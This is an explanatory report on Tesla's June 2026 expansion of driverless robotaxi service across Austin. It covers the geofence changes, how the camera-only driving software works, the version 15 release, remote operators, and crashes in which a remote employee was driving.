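# Tesla's unsupervised robotaxi service across the Austin metro area

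## What Tesla announced on 3 June 2026

Tesla Robotaxi is a ride-hailing service that Tesla runs in Austin, Texas, and several other American cities, using cars driven by software. On 3 June 2026, the service's X account posted: "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area." Tesla calls a ride *unsupervised* when no Tesla employee is in the car, though staff may still help remotely. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, confirmed the news in his own post. He wrote "greater Austin area", according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Zone in Austin More Than Doubles in Size* (2026), an article on the news page of a Tesla accessories shop.

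The news agency Reuters covered the announcement the same day. In *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin*, Babu reported that customers in the city sometimes waited more than 30 minutes for a car. Babu also cited a presentation by Austin officials, who put Tesla's vehicles in the city at roughly 50 and those of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at more than 250. About 20 Teslas ran without an employee aboard, according to Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026). Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, is a persistent critic of the programme, but its count comes from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that logs the cars. Tesla's post described where those cars may go but did not mention adding any.

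### The terms

A *safety monitor* is a Tesla employee who rides in the car and can intervene. For most of 2025, the monitor in Austin sat in the front passenger seat, away from the steering wheel and pedals, and moved to the driver's seat for freeway trips, according to Teslarati's *Tesla sends clear message to Waymo with latest Austin Robotaxi move* (October 2025). A monitored ride can therefore look driverless in a photograph, which explains some of the confusion about when driverless service began.

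A *geofence* is the mapped boundary within which the service accepts trips. Until June 2026, Austin in effect had two. Cars with a Tesla monitor on board could operate anywhere inside the outer boundary, while cars without one were limited to a much smaller area within it. News reports often used the word "driverless" when giving the size of the outer area, although most of that area was closed to cars without a monitor.

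Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International. At level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At level 4, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as a geofence or dry weather, and if something goes wrong it reaches a safe stop without relying on a human. The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how well the car drives, so a level 4 car could crash more often than a level 2 car with an attentive driver.

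Tesla sells its driving software to car owners as Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, it is a level 2 system that the owner must supervise. By mid-2026 Tesla offered this supervised version in ten territories, according to the trade publication Just Auto. The robotaxis run a version of the same software that Musk described at launch as improved. The main difference is that an owner using FSD is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, while a robotaxi with no employee aboard has nobody in the car to do so, and the system therefore has to perform at level 4.

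Tesla's Robotaxi brand covers more than one kind of ride. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the cars have a human driver and use the level 2 system, according to Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised 'Robotaxi' area in Austin* (2026). Figures for "Tesla's robotaxi fleet" that combine the Bay Area and Texas therefore mix two different services.

Nearly everyone compares Tesla with Waymo, which began carrying passengers in Austin in March 2025, three months before Tesla did. Waymo's cars there have no one at the wheel. They use radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) in addition to cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. According to Electrek, Waymo had about 3,000 robotaxis across the United States in June 2026 and was completing more than 500,000 paid trips a week.

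The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator in this field, sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. Its Standing General Order also requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Much of what outsiders know about Tesla's crashes in Austin comes from those reports.

### What changed on the map

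On 3 June, Tesla began allowing its robotaxis without a monitor to make trips anywhere in the service's full geofence. Electrek reported that these cars could previously operate only in a small part of South Austin, although the service as a whole was available throughout the city.

Tesla North's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxis Hit All of Austin in Massive Expansion* (2026) lists the suburbs of Pflugerville and Manor as part of the new area, along with major highways including Interstate 35. Teslarati's *Tesla responds to Robotaxi skeptics with a massive move in Austin* adds Austin-Bergstrom airport and Tesla's own plant, Gigafactory Texas. Briefly's *Tesla reveals it has expanded its Robotaxi fleet in Austin* shows that Tesla had already brought the airport and the plant inside the geofence in August 2025, but only for cars with a Tesla employee on board as a monitor. In June, customers could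 for the first time ride to the airport without one.

It is less clear whether the outer boundary also moved. It had enclosed roughly 245 square miles since the previous autumn. Teslarati wrote that Tesla had more than doubled the geofence itself, and Tesla North reported the same of the "operating zone". The phrase "more than doubled" seems to come from the first posts on X that morning. According to Basenor's running updates, those posts were about the *unsupervised* area, which had more than doubled to about 245 square miles. That would mean the inner area had grown to fill the outer one. But Basenor later reported that the service extended beyond 245 square miles. Tesla's post gave no figure. The growth of the area open to cars without a monitor is well documented, but the evidence for a larger outer boundary is weaker.

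"The entire Austin Metro area" is a loose description. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service to the entire Austin Metro Area* took the post's wording literally and gave the service area as about 4,286 square miles, the size of the official metropolitan area. That can't be right if the geofence was anywhere near the size that other accounts give. An area of 245 square miles is about 6 percent of the official metro area, and twice that is about 11 percent. Many residents of the official metro area lived outside the service. The post makes better sense if "metro area" means the city and its nearer suburbs.

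Reports also conflict on who could order a ride. Tesla North said access was still by invitation, while Teslarati described the Austin expansion as open to people who already had access to the app. In April, Tesla had said that anyone in the Houston area with the app could hail a car from its new service there. People with access in Austin could now request trips across a far larger area, but the number of driverless cars had recently fallen. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) reported 20 on the tracker, down from 27 on 13 May.

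### The year before the announcement

Tesla opened the service to invited riders on 22 June 2025. It started small, with 10 or 12 cars in a limited area, each with an employee in the passenger seat, and Tesla also watched remotely (Condon, 2025, *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*). The launch was late, as Musk had been promising driverless Teslas for "next year" since 2019.

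The first geofence covered about 20 square miles. Tesla enlarged it in July and again in early August, to about 91 square miles, which roughly matched Waymo's area in the city. On 26 August Tesla expanded it to 173 square miles, a figure the company supplied to correct an earlier report of 171, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Robotaxi Service Area in Austin Ahead of Public Launch* (2025). Tesla said at the time that it had also increased the number of cars by half, but didn't say how many there were. Accounts differ on whether freeway trips began in late August or in September.

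In its last expansion of 2025, in late October, Tesla extended the service area north and west to about 243 square miles, roughly twelve times its original size four months earlier. Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Austin Robotaxi Geofence by Nearly 50%* (2025) noted that all of the cars still carried a monitor. The 2025 expansions are therefore evidence that Tesla was willing to run its software on more roads with an employee in the car, but not evidence about running it without one.

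On 22 January 2026, Musk announced that Tesla had started giving rides in Austin with no monitor in the car. These were the first such rides for the public, and for some weeks they were very hard to get. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ status check*, written in February, reports that other Tesla cars with monitors inside followed the driverless ones, and Tesla confirmed this on its earnings call a few days after the announcement. Elluswamy spoke of only "a few unsupervised vehicles" mixed into the fleet. One enthusiast, David Moss, took 58 rides over a week before he got one without a monitor. Within a week of the announcement, the driverless cars had disappeared from Robotaxi Tracker.

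An outside tracker can miss cars, so their disappearance doesn't prove that the rides stopped, and Electrek says that very few were available afterwards. But Moss's experience is consistent with what the tracker showed. The cars also covered only a tiny area, a corridor along South Congress Avenue and Lamar Street. Electrek guessed, plausibly, that Tesla was keeping them in a small, well-mapped district to reduce the chance of an accident.

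Tesla enlarged the inner area at the end of March. Sightings on social media suggested that four to eight Model Ys were then running without a monitor, out of an Austin fleet of perhaps 37 to 42 cars. Electrek reported that the chase cars seemed to be gone, with staff watching from a distance instead.

On 18 April Tesla announced service in Dallas and Houston. Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* (2026) reported that users who studied the company's maps put the Houston area at about 25 square miles. It lay in the suburbs northwest of the centre. The Dallas area was about the same size but included downtown. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) found just two cars operating in Houston. Tesla offered rides without a monitor from the start in both cities, but kept the territory and the number of cars very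 small. In Austin it had started with monitors and widened the map for seven months before removing any of them.

Most robotaxis in Austin still had an employee on board. Axios reported in the same April article that the city had more than 40 robotaxis, of which only about a dozen were fully driverless. Most of the others had a safety driver behind the wheel, so in much of the fleet the employee had by then moved from the passenger seat to the driver's seat. The post about the entire metro area followed six weeks later.

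### Why 3 June was not the first driverless launch

Some news outlets wrongly reported the announcement as the start of Tesla's driverless rides in Austin. The News International's *Tesla officially rolls out first driverless robotaxis in Austin* (2026) makes this mistake in both its title and its text. RTTNews' *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Service In Austin* goes further and describes the expansion as the launch of the service itself. The service was almost a year old by then, and Tesla had been giving rides without a monitor since 22 January. Waymo had been running driverless taxis in the city since March 2025, before Tesla's service began.

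The error can be traced to Reuters, which wrote that Tesla "was rolling out its unsupervised robotaxis" in the Austin area. That is accurate but misleading to readers who don't know that these cars were already operating in part of the area. The News International used nearly the same sentence and put the word "first" above it. The Reuters article mentioned that the service had been operating for nearly a year, but it did not distinguish the months with monitors from those without.

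Not every Tesla robotaxi in Austin had lost its monitor by 3 June. Tesla North reported in *Tesla’s Robotaxi Turns 1. Here’s How Far It’s Actually Come* (2026), published for the anniversary later that month, that Tesla had removed the monitors "entirely earlier this year". That is hard to reconcile with most cars still having one as late as April, or with later reporting. Only on 20 August did Bonk (2026) report that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, and the article's title was still tentative: *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

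In its 3 June post, Tesla said that cars without a monitor could drive anywhere in the service area, but it did not say how many of its cars had no monitor. The total distance these cars had driven was still small. On 22 July, Tesla reported more than 380,000 driverless miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), and by October the total had passed 3.3 million.

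## How the cars drive without a person inside

A Tesla robotaxi makes its driving decisions on a computer in the car. Remote staff can help over a data connection, but Musk told investors in April 2026 that a Tesla does not need a mobile signal to drive safely (Tesla, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from three talks by Elluswamy: *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (October 2025), *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (February 2026) and a June 2026 talk with the same title. He ended each talk by inviting engineers to work at Tesla, and he left out much that a regulator would want to know.

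### From camera image to steering command

The cars have seven or eight 5-megapixel video cameras, depending on the model. The video goes into a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values, called parameters, that are set through training rather than written by engineers. The network also receives the car's speed, the route, some map data and sound, which helps it detect sirens. It outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking.

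Elluswamy said in February that the computer issues 36 commands a second, or one about every 28 milliseconds. At 40 miles per hour, the car travels about half a metre in that time.

The car needs earlier images as well as the latest one, for instance to remember who arrived first at a four-way stop. Elluswamy uses 30 seconds of video as an illustration and estimates that it comes to about two billion tokens, the units of data that the network processes. Eight cameras running at 36 frames a second would record some 43 billion pixels in that time, so each token would represent roughly 20 pixels. Tesla has not said how much video the car keeps.

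The hard part is training the network to turn two billion tokens into two numbers for the right reasons. If tree branches happened to be moving in many scenes where drivers braked, the network could learn to brake for moving branches. Elluswamy used this example in June to explain why the training needs so much varied data.

Engineers call this design *end-to-end* because a single network handles every step from camera input to control of the car. A modular system instead uses one program to detect objects, another to predict how they will move and a third to plan a path. Tesla's earlier software was modular. Its 2022 release notes, which Tesla North transcribed in *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes [LIST]*, describe a separate network for lanes that combined video with coarse map data, such as the number of lanes and how they connect.

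Elluswamy's main argument for the change is that modules lose information when they pass results to each other. He showed a clip of a car waiting for chickens to cross a road. A module that reports only "bird, two metres from the kerb" leaves out the leg movements that show whether the bird means to cross. He also argues that hand-written rules can conflict. A large puddle can make it impossible to follow both "avoid deep puddles" and "stay out of the oncoming lane", and the right choice depends on how far ahead the road is visible. The network processes the whole scene at once. Elluswamy conceded in 2025 that a modular system is much easier to debug.

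Tesla partly addresses the debugging problem by having the same network also produce the positions of nearby vehicles, the state of traffic lights, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the street, and an explanation in words. After a mistake, engineers can check these outputs to find out what the network misread. The car doesn't have time to produce all of these outputs while driving. A correct description of a scene also doesn't prove that the steering command depended on it, so Elluswamy goes too far when he says such checks let Tesla "make guarantees" about rare situations.

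Elluswamy describes the software's output as steering and acceleration for the next moment. But one of his clips includes a graph of planned speed, and the newest version of FSD draws the car's intended path on the screen, so the software evidently plans further ahead than one command. Tesla has not explained whether the car follows that longer plan or only displays it.

All of this runs on a computer that Tesla calls AI4 or Hardware 4. It has two chips, each with its own power supply and a copy of the network. The chips check each other, and if one fails, the other can drive. Elluswamy said that while both are working, Tesla uses them together to make the car drive more intelligently, but he didn't say how much worse it drives on one.

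### Training and simulation

Part of the training is imitation, in which the network learns from camera recordings to reproduce what a human driver did next. Tesla's advantage is the number of cars that can supply recordings. Elluswamy estimates that the whole fleet produces 500 years of driving every day, which is plausible. Tesla counts over three million of its cars in the United States, which together drive more than 30 billion miles a year. At an average of 30 miles per hour, those cars alone would produce about 310 years of driving a day.

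Tesla collects only a small part of the data its cars record, because most driving is uneventful. Small neural networks in the cars detect particular scenes, such as a fire engine crossing. Another method compares what the network predicted with what happened, and saves the clip when the two differ. Tesla thus collects clips of events that are too rare or dangerous to stage.

Elluswamy's best evidence that this works is a motorway clip in which a car ahead begins to spin, hits the barrier and bounces back. The Tesla starts braking before the impact, while the other car is still moving out of its path, and brakes fairly hard, at about 4 metres per second squared. In June he showed a driverless robotaxi swerving around cyclists who had fallen in front of it. The clips are impressive, but Tesla chose them, and they don't show how often the software fails in similar situations.

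A network trained to imitate recorded driving can predict the recordings very well and still drive badly, because its own small errors take it into positions that no recording covers. Tesla therefore also tests the driving network with a second network, the *world simulator*. Given the recent video and a steering or braking command, the simulator generates the next video frame for all eight cameras. The driving network then responds with a new command, and this loop can run for minutes without a real car.

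Tesla uses the simulator to replay old mistakes. In one case, a car had passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. When engineers ran newer software on the same scene, it gave the pedestrian more room. Engineers can also alter an ordinary recording so that another car cuts in, or train the network further by penalizing simulated collisions and rewarding good driving.

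The reliability of these tests depends on how accurately the generated world matches the real one. In the replay with the dog, a stop sign from the original street was missing. Elluswamy pointed this out and said it wasn't the important detail, which is fair for a test about a pedestrian, but the same error would invalidate a test about junctions. He also argues that the two networks can check each other, since Tesla trains them differently and gives the simulator information that the driving network lacks. But both learn from the same collection of driving data, so both could fail on an event that is absent from it.

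Tesla employees also test real cars, driving a quality-assurance fleet across the country. After an intervention, engineers simulate what would have happened without it. Elluswamy told investors in April that Tesla uses the results to decide whether to expand. He didn't give the intervention rate or the threshold it has to meet.

### How the robotaxi version differs

The robotaxis are close to the cars Tesla sells. IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's July earnings call, lists only two additions to the standard Model Y: a communications module on the rear window, named Project Halo, and a washer for the rear camera. The washer is there because an empty robotaxi has no one to wipe a dirty lens.

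The software differs more, though nobody outside Tesla can say by how much. In April, Elluswamy described the robotaxis' software as "essentially 14.3 variants", but he did not explain how it differed from version 14.3, then the current release for owners. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reported that Tesla had begun sending that release to cars with Hardware 4.

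A robotaxi's task also differs from that of an owner's car. Tesla tells owners that FSD can drive "almost anywhere" under their supervision, in release notes that Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* reproduces. A robotaxi only has to handle the streets inside its geofence, but it has no driver to correct it. Elluswamy stresses that the software generalises well, and says it had no Chinese training data when Tesla first released it in China. Musk was more cautious in April about letting owners' cars drive unsupervised, and wanted to open one area at a time after checking for unusually complex junctions, poor road markings and difficult weather.

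Musk also said on that call that the problems holding the robotaxis back were mostly about convenience, not safety. Some cars were too cautious to cross railway lines. Others kept circling the block, trying to turn into a road that was closed for construction. In Austin, a line of them once waited behind a bus that a Waymo had hit, apparently because their software predicted that the bus would move. Convenience and safety overlap more than Musk suggests, because a car that stops in a junction is a hazard to everyone else. Remote staff have to resolve these problems, which a driver in an owner's car would solve in seconds.

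### Cameras against lidar, radar and maps

The second chip in Tesla's AI4 computer protects a robotaxi if the other chip fails. It doesn't help when glare washes out a camera's image, because both chips receive the same image. Tesla's design differs most from Waymo's in how it handles this problem.

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches it from each direction. It can read signs and traffic lights, which lidar and radar can't, and it is cheap. But it doesn't measure distance, so the software has to infer that from an object's apparent size, the perspective of the road and the way the image changes as the car moves. If the software judges by size alone and overestimates the width of a car 100 metres away by 5 percent, it will place that car about 5 metres too far away.

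Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and is typically accurate to within centimetres. Because it emits its own light, it works as well at night as by day, but heavy rain, fog and spray scatter the pulses. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through rain and fog much better, and it also directly measures how fast an object is approaching. Its picture is coarse, so it may detect something ahead without showing clearly what it is or which lane it is in.

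Waymo also prepares a detailed map of the streets before it offers rides there, so the car can compare what it senses with where the kerbs, lanes and signals should be. Tesla does not use such detailed maps, though Elluswamy listed maps among its network's inputs in June.

Combining several kinds of sensor helps because they fail in different conditions. If a camera system and a lidar system each missed one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same obstacle only once in a million. Real failures are partly related, since heavy rain impairs both, so the true gain is smaller. Using several kinds of sensor also adds complexity. When they disagree, the software has to choose which reading to use, and a car that brakes for every doubtful signal is uncomfortable and unsafe to ride in.

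*奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026) cites analysts at the Chinese investment bank CICC who expect Tesla's camera-only design and its own factories to lower the cost of each car. In the same article, a finance chief at Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, points out that charging, insurance, maintenance and remote staff also make up a large share of total costs, so a cheaper car won't be enough if those costs stay high.

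On Tesla's earnings call of 22 July 2026, Elluswamy called the robotaxis' safety record a huge validation of the company's camera-based approach. He said they had driven 380,000 driverless miles across six cities without a major accident, and that the crashes Tesla had reported all involved other vehicles hitting a stationary Tesla. So-called experts, he said, had always claimed that safe driving required lidar, radar and detailed maps (Sina Finance, *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript*, 2026).

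The cars' 380,000 miles without a serious crash were evidence that a car using only cameras can carry passengers on ordinary streets, but weak evidence about the rate of serious crashes, which are so rare that many human drivers would also go that far without one. With no serious crashes in that distance, the usual statistical rule (divide three by the number of miles) excludes only rates higher than about one per 127,000 miles. The record also doesn't show whether the same cars would have been safer with lidar.

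In February, an audience member asked Elluswamy why he was so sure about cameras, and he replied that people had driven to the event using their eyes. He sees driving as a problem of intelligence rather than sensors, because the cameras already capture enough information and the hard part is extracting it. Engineers relied on lidar in the early driverless competitions because software then was too weak to extract that information from camera images.

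This argument is persuasive for most driving. The engineering objections concern moments when the cameras don't capture the information the software needs. Low sun can overwhelm part of a camera's sensor, leaving a white patch without detail. In the dark, an unlit pedestrian reflects little light, and the image becomes noisy or blurred. Raindrops on the lens hide part of the view. A better network can make up for some of this by using earlier frames or slowing the car, but it can't recover details that no camera recorded. The comparison with people also sets a low standard, since Tesla promises a car much safer than a human driver.

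Tesla has conceded more on glare than on any other objection. Musk had spoken of a breakthrough called direct photon counting, in which the software works from raw measurements of light. On an April call, an analyst asked whether Tesla had finished deploying it, since a recent NHTSA filing suggested it had not. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, answered that Tesla had changed the cameras in newer cars and that the filing concerned older ones. If so, software alone may not have been enough. Another executive said on the same call that recent versions make FSD unavailable when residue or something similar obscures a camera's view. The driver takes over in an owner's car, but a driverless car has to stop somewhere safe, and Tesla has not described how it does this with an impaired view.

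In June, Elluswamy showed a Tesla driving through fog and said it was no problem, but one clip can't settle that. To answer the objections, Tesla would have to publish results by weather and light, including the trips it declined or cut short. Waymo still objects to the camera-only approach. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, challenged it in a keynote address that Prior (2026) reported in early August in *Waymo Co-CEO Challenges Tesla's (NASDAQ: TSLA) Camera-Only Robotaxi Approach*.

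### Why Musk waited for version 15

Musk had given a reason for keeping the number of driverless cars small before Tesla opened the whole Austin service area to them in June. In early April, he responded to reviews of version 14.3 of the driving software by pointing to version 15. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026) reports his claim that version 15 would be far safer than a human driver and could handle complex situations without supervision. Its neural network would be about ten times as large.

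Tesla had earlier presented version 14.3 as the last major piece it needed, and on the April earnings call an investor asked whether that was still true. Musk said it was for unsupervised driving itself. But he said Tesla knew of further changes that would make the cars safer, and it "wouldn't be right for us to go to very large scale" without them.

A fault that 20 cars run into once in three years would occur about once a day among 20,000, so the company and the public need better software as the fleet grows. The risk to an individual passenger, though, doesn't depend on how many other cars Tesla is running, and Tesla was already selling rides on 14.3. In July, Musk described the requirement as "five nines", or 99.999 percent reliability, and called it the only real constraint on the service. He didn't say what he was counting, and one failure in 100,000 trips is a very different standard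 from one in 100,000 miles.

On the same July call, Elluswamy said the robotaxis were already running an early form of version 15. Tesla had planned seven lines of improvement, and the cars had about 40 percent of them. He did not say when the cars switched or which improvements were still missing.

Owners had to wait until 21 November 2026, when Tesla began sending version 15.0.1 to members of its early-access programme. According to the release notes described in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026), Tesla upgraded every part of the driving network. The main change is a new vision encoder, the part that turns camera images into an internal description of the scene. It was trained on millions of internet videos, and Tesla uses it in owners' cars, in the robotaxis and in its humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla also lists better detection of road signs, small animals,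 debris and potholes; avoidance of deep standing water; and more natural speeds in school zones and bad weather. The driving features require Hardware 4, and the general release was due in December.

Tesla says the new encoder lets its cars drive 25 times as far between critical interventions, but it has not published the rate before or after. Electrek estimated, according to Faisal, that version 15 would go roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 for its predecessor. Even at the better rate, a fleet would encounter about 200 situations calling for a critical intervention in 10 million miles, which gives an idea of how much the software still has to handle when nobody is there to intervene. The number of crashes could differ, because a critical intervention doesn't always prevent one and the robotaxis keep to selected areas.

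According to *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026), Musk says the robotaxis run the same version 15 that owners received. Schock adds that the release notes don't mention driverless operation. Owners still have to supervise the car.

Driverless mileage rose sharply well before owners received version 15, but by then the robotaxis already had part of it. In early June, Tesla had about 20 driverless cars in Austin, fewer than in May, and they ran variants of version 14.3. In July it began driverless rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to the shareholder update that EVwire quotes. Total driverless mileage then rose from 380,000 miles on 22 July to more than 3.3 million by October, weeks before version 15's November release to owners. It had reached 10 million by early December, as 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reported from Tesla's shareholder meeting.

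That is a 26-fold increase in about 19 weeks, or 19 percent a week on average. It fits Elluswamy's July prediction that weekly growth would stay in double digits for the rest of the year. He was talking about miles, but S&P Global (2026) summarised the forecast as fleet growth. Miles can grow even if the fleet doesn't, because Tesla can keep the same cars on the road for longer.

In April, Musk hoped the service would operate in about a dozen states by the end of 2026, but in early December it covered only eight cities in two states. Tesla has not published a comparison of driverless results for software versions 14.3 and 15, so it is unclear how much of the service's growth came from better software and how much from a decision to run more cars for more hours.

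## What human staff still do from a distance

Tesla's driverless cars still depend on employees in Austin and Palo Alto, California, when the software can't continue. These employees can advise a car on what to do and, in some cases, drive it themselves. Much of what the public knows about them comes from Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who questioned seven companies in February 2026. All seven, including Waymo, had remote staff and refused to tell him how often those staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

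### What happens when a car gets stuck

If a robotaxi's software can't work out how to get past a lane closed by cones, the car should first stop somewhere safe and then ask remote staff for help. It has to be safe without a reply, because the connection may fail or the staff may be busy. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that its trucks can stay safe on their own if a request goes unanswered, for instance by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

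Motional, a robotaxi developer, described the next steps in a letter that Markey published together with Interiano's. The car describes the situation and proposes a plan to a person at the company's centre in Las Vegas. That person can use the outside cameras and sensors but can't see into the cabin. They approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. The software then checks the road again, and the car moves only if the software finds the way clear. If none of this works, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send someone out to it.

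Motional also told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. It almost certainly had to count the sessions to calculate those shares, so it presumably has the figure Markey wanted.

Tesla has published less about its own procedure. In two of the crashes described below, the request came from the safety monitor, who could see that the car wasn't making progress. In an empty car, either the software or someone at a distance has to notice the problem. This can be hard because a car may keep moving when it has a problem it can't solve, like the robotaxis that Musk described in April as circling the block.

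If advice doesn't work, Tesla's operators may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" as a last resort, the company wrote in a letter to Markey dated 26 March. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, an operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. All of these operators are Tesla employees. eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reports that they must have held a US driving licence for at least three years, have a clean driving record and undergo drug testing. The other six companies told Markey that their remote workers never drive the vehicles.

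### Why advice and remote driving count differently

SAE's standard for the levels of automation separates *remote assistance*, in which a person advises the car, from *remote driving*, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates it from a distance. It does so because the levels classify how much of the driving a system does itself. If someone in an office tells a car to pass a parked lorry on the left, the software still has to find a gap, watch for cyclists and brake if one appears, so it is doing all the driving, as level 4 requires. If the person in the office steers and brakes, that person is the driver until they hand control back to the software.

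Remote driving also depends far more on the data connection. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time, and the operator still has to react to an image that is already out of date. The average one-way delays that companies gave Markey ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Tesla gave no figure, although it is the company whose operators drive remotely. There is no federal limit on the delay, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was working on a bill that would include one.

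Delay matters less when the remote worker only gives advice, because the software can reject a suggestion that no longer fits the scene. But it can still act on wrong information. According to Markey's report, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. This counts as remote assistance because the software did all the driving, but the mistake could have killed a child.

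Waymo does have a tool that comes close to remote driving. A trained employee can prompt a stuck car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told Markey in February that it had never used this function outside training, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Both companies had therefore foreseen that cars would get stuck, but Tesla gave its operators more freedom to move them, and they have used it on public roads.

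### Five crashes with a remote operator driving

In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin stopped at the side of a street and failed to move forward. The monitor in the passenger seat asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated and turned left, and the car went up the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor suffered minor injuries but did not go to hospital, according to WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

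In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took over the stopped car and drove it straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site. The car hit the barricade at about 9 mph, scraping its front left wing and tyre. Neither car was carrying passengers.

Both operators were driving at less than 10 mph, so the speed limit Tesla described to Markey would not have prevented either crash. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher on self-driving vehicles, told WIRED that the crashes raised questions about how much the operators could see, how sharp the picture was and how long it took to reach them. These questions are relevant because a fence and a barricade are not hard to see from the driver's seat.

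The public learned of these two crashes only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the written narratives in its reports to NHTSA. Markey had asked the companies to describe any crash in which remote staff played a part. The report his office published on 31 March does not mention either crash.

The Houston crash also happened in May. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. Tesla wrote that the car "entered a grassy slope" while receiving remote support, and that the operator then hit a hidden tree stump. The speed was 2 mph and nobody was hurt. In its narrative, Tesla calls the person a "remote assistance operator", but on the form it listed the driver as "Remote (Commercial / Test)". Electrek and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, note that Tesla had never used that entry before.

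A single crash can't establish how often the cars need rescuing, though Electrek treats this one as a sign of it because Tesla had only three active cars in Houston and had launched there about a month earlier. Electrek also notes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but companies don't file crash reports about interventions that go well. Nobody outside Tesla can tell whether three crashes was a bad record without knowing how many times operators have driven cars out of trouble safely.

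By November the count of these crashes had risen to five, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) by Brad Munchen, a critic of Tesla who writes the newsletter Motorhead. He writes that in four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. Those four include the crashes involving the fence, the barricade and the tree stump. The narrative of the fifth gives no reason for the takeover. Munchen's article is this report's only source for the two most recent crashes, and it doesn't describe them individually.

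He dates three of the five crashes after 22 January 2026, when Tesla began offering rides without a monitor. This fits the other evidence if the three are the Houston crash and the two later ones. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Tesla's filing, gives only the month of the January crash, so it may also have happened after the 22nd, which would make four. But that car had a monitor, so at most three of the crashes can have involved a car without one.

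### How Tesla filled in the forms

The same copy supports two of Motorhead's complaints about Tesla's paperwork. He found that in two of the five reports Tesla had not marked a remote operator as the driver. In one of them, the January report, Tesla entered "None" for the type of driver or operator, although the narrative describes an operator taking control. Tesla made the same entry in a report filed in July, also in Platform Aeronaut's collection, about a collision between an SUV and a stationary robotaxi at an intersection. A reader sorting the reports by that field alone could not tell the two situations apart.

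The other unmarked report must be the one about the fence crash, since Houston was the first crash that Tesla coded as remote. So Tesla has used the correct entry for every such crash since. Its reporting has improved, at least on this point.

Munchen also objects that Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, even though a person was driving. The January report does contain that entry, but it may be less misleading than it looks. NHTSA's order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the entry could mean only that the software had been driving until shortly before the crash. Still, a reader who sees "verified engaged" and "None" together would conclude that the software had hit the barricade.

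### What the crashes imply about Waymo and level 4

Motorhead says that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports filed since 2021 by Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. This matches what both companies told Markey, and Waymo's statement that it had never used its 2 mph function on the road would explain it. However, Munchen did the search himself, and his result matches only the companies' own accounts. The comparison also favours Waymo and Zoox because the software is still driving when a remote worker's bad advice contributes to a crash, so his search would not count it.

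Five of the 43 robotaxi crashes that Munchen counts for Tesla had a remote driver. The other two companies filed far more reports, none with a remote driver. The most likely explanation is that, of the three companies, only Tesla permits remote driving.

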